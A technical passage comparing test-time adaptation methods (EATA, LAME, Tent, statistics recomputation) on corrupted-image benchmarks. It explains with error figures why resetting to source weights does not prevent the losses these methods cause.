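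Resetting does not help a method that fails as soon as it meets runs of one class, because it fails again after each reset. On Hoang and colleagues' CIFAR-10-C stream, EATA's error was already 81.6% on the first visit, compared with 43.5% for the source model. One alternative is LAME, which adjusts the predictions for each batch without changing any weights, so harmful updates cannot build up. Its error was 31.1% on that stream, and it also beat the source model on CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C, but on DomainNet it was slightly worse, at 45.6% against 45.3%.

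Even recomputing the statistics can lower accuracy when the images have barely changed. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* tested all 75 combinations of corruption and severity in CIFAR-10-C, starting from the source weights each time. Tent lowered accuracy in six of them, and recomputing the statistics lowered it in seven. These were mostly mild changes in brightness, fog or contrast that the source model already handled well. For the mildest change in brightness, Tent lowered accuracy by 1.14 points and recomputing the statistics lowered it by 0.79. Resets can't prevent these losses, because they occur even when the model has just started from its source weights.
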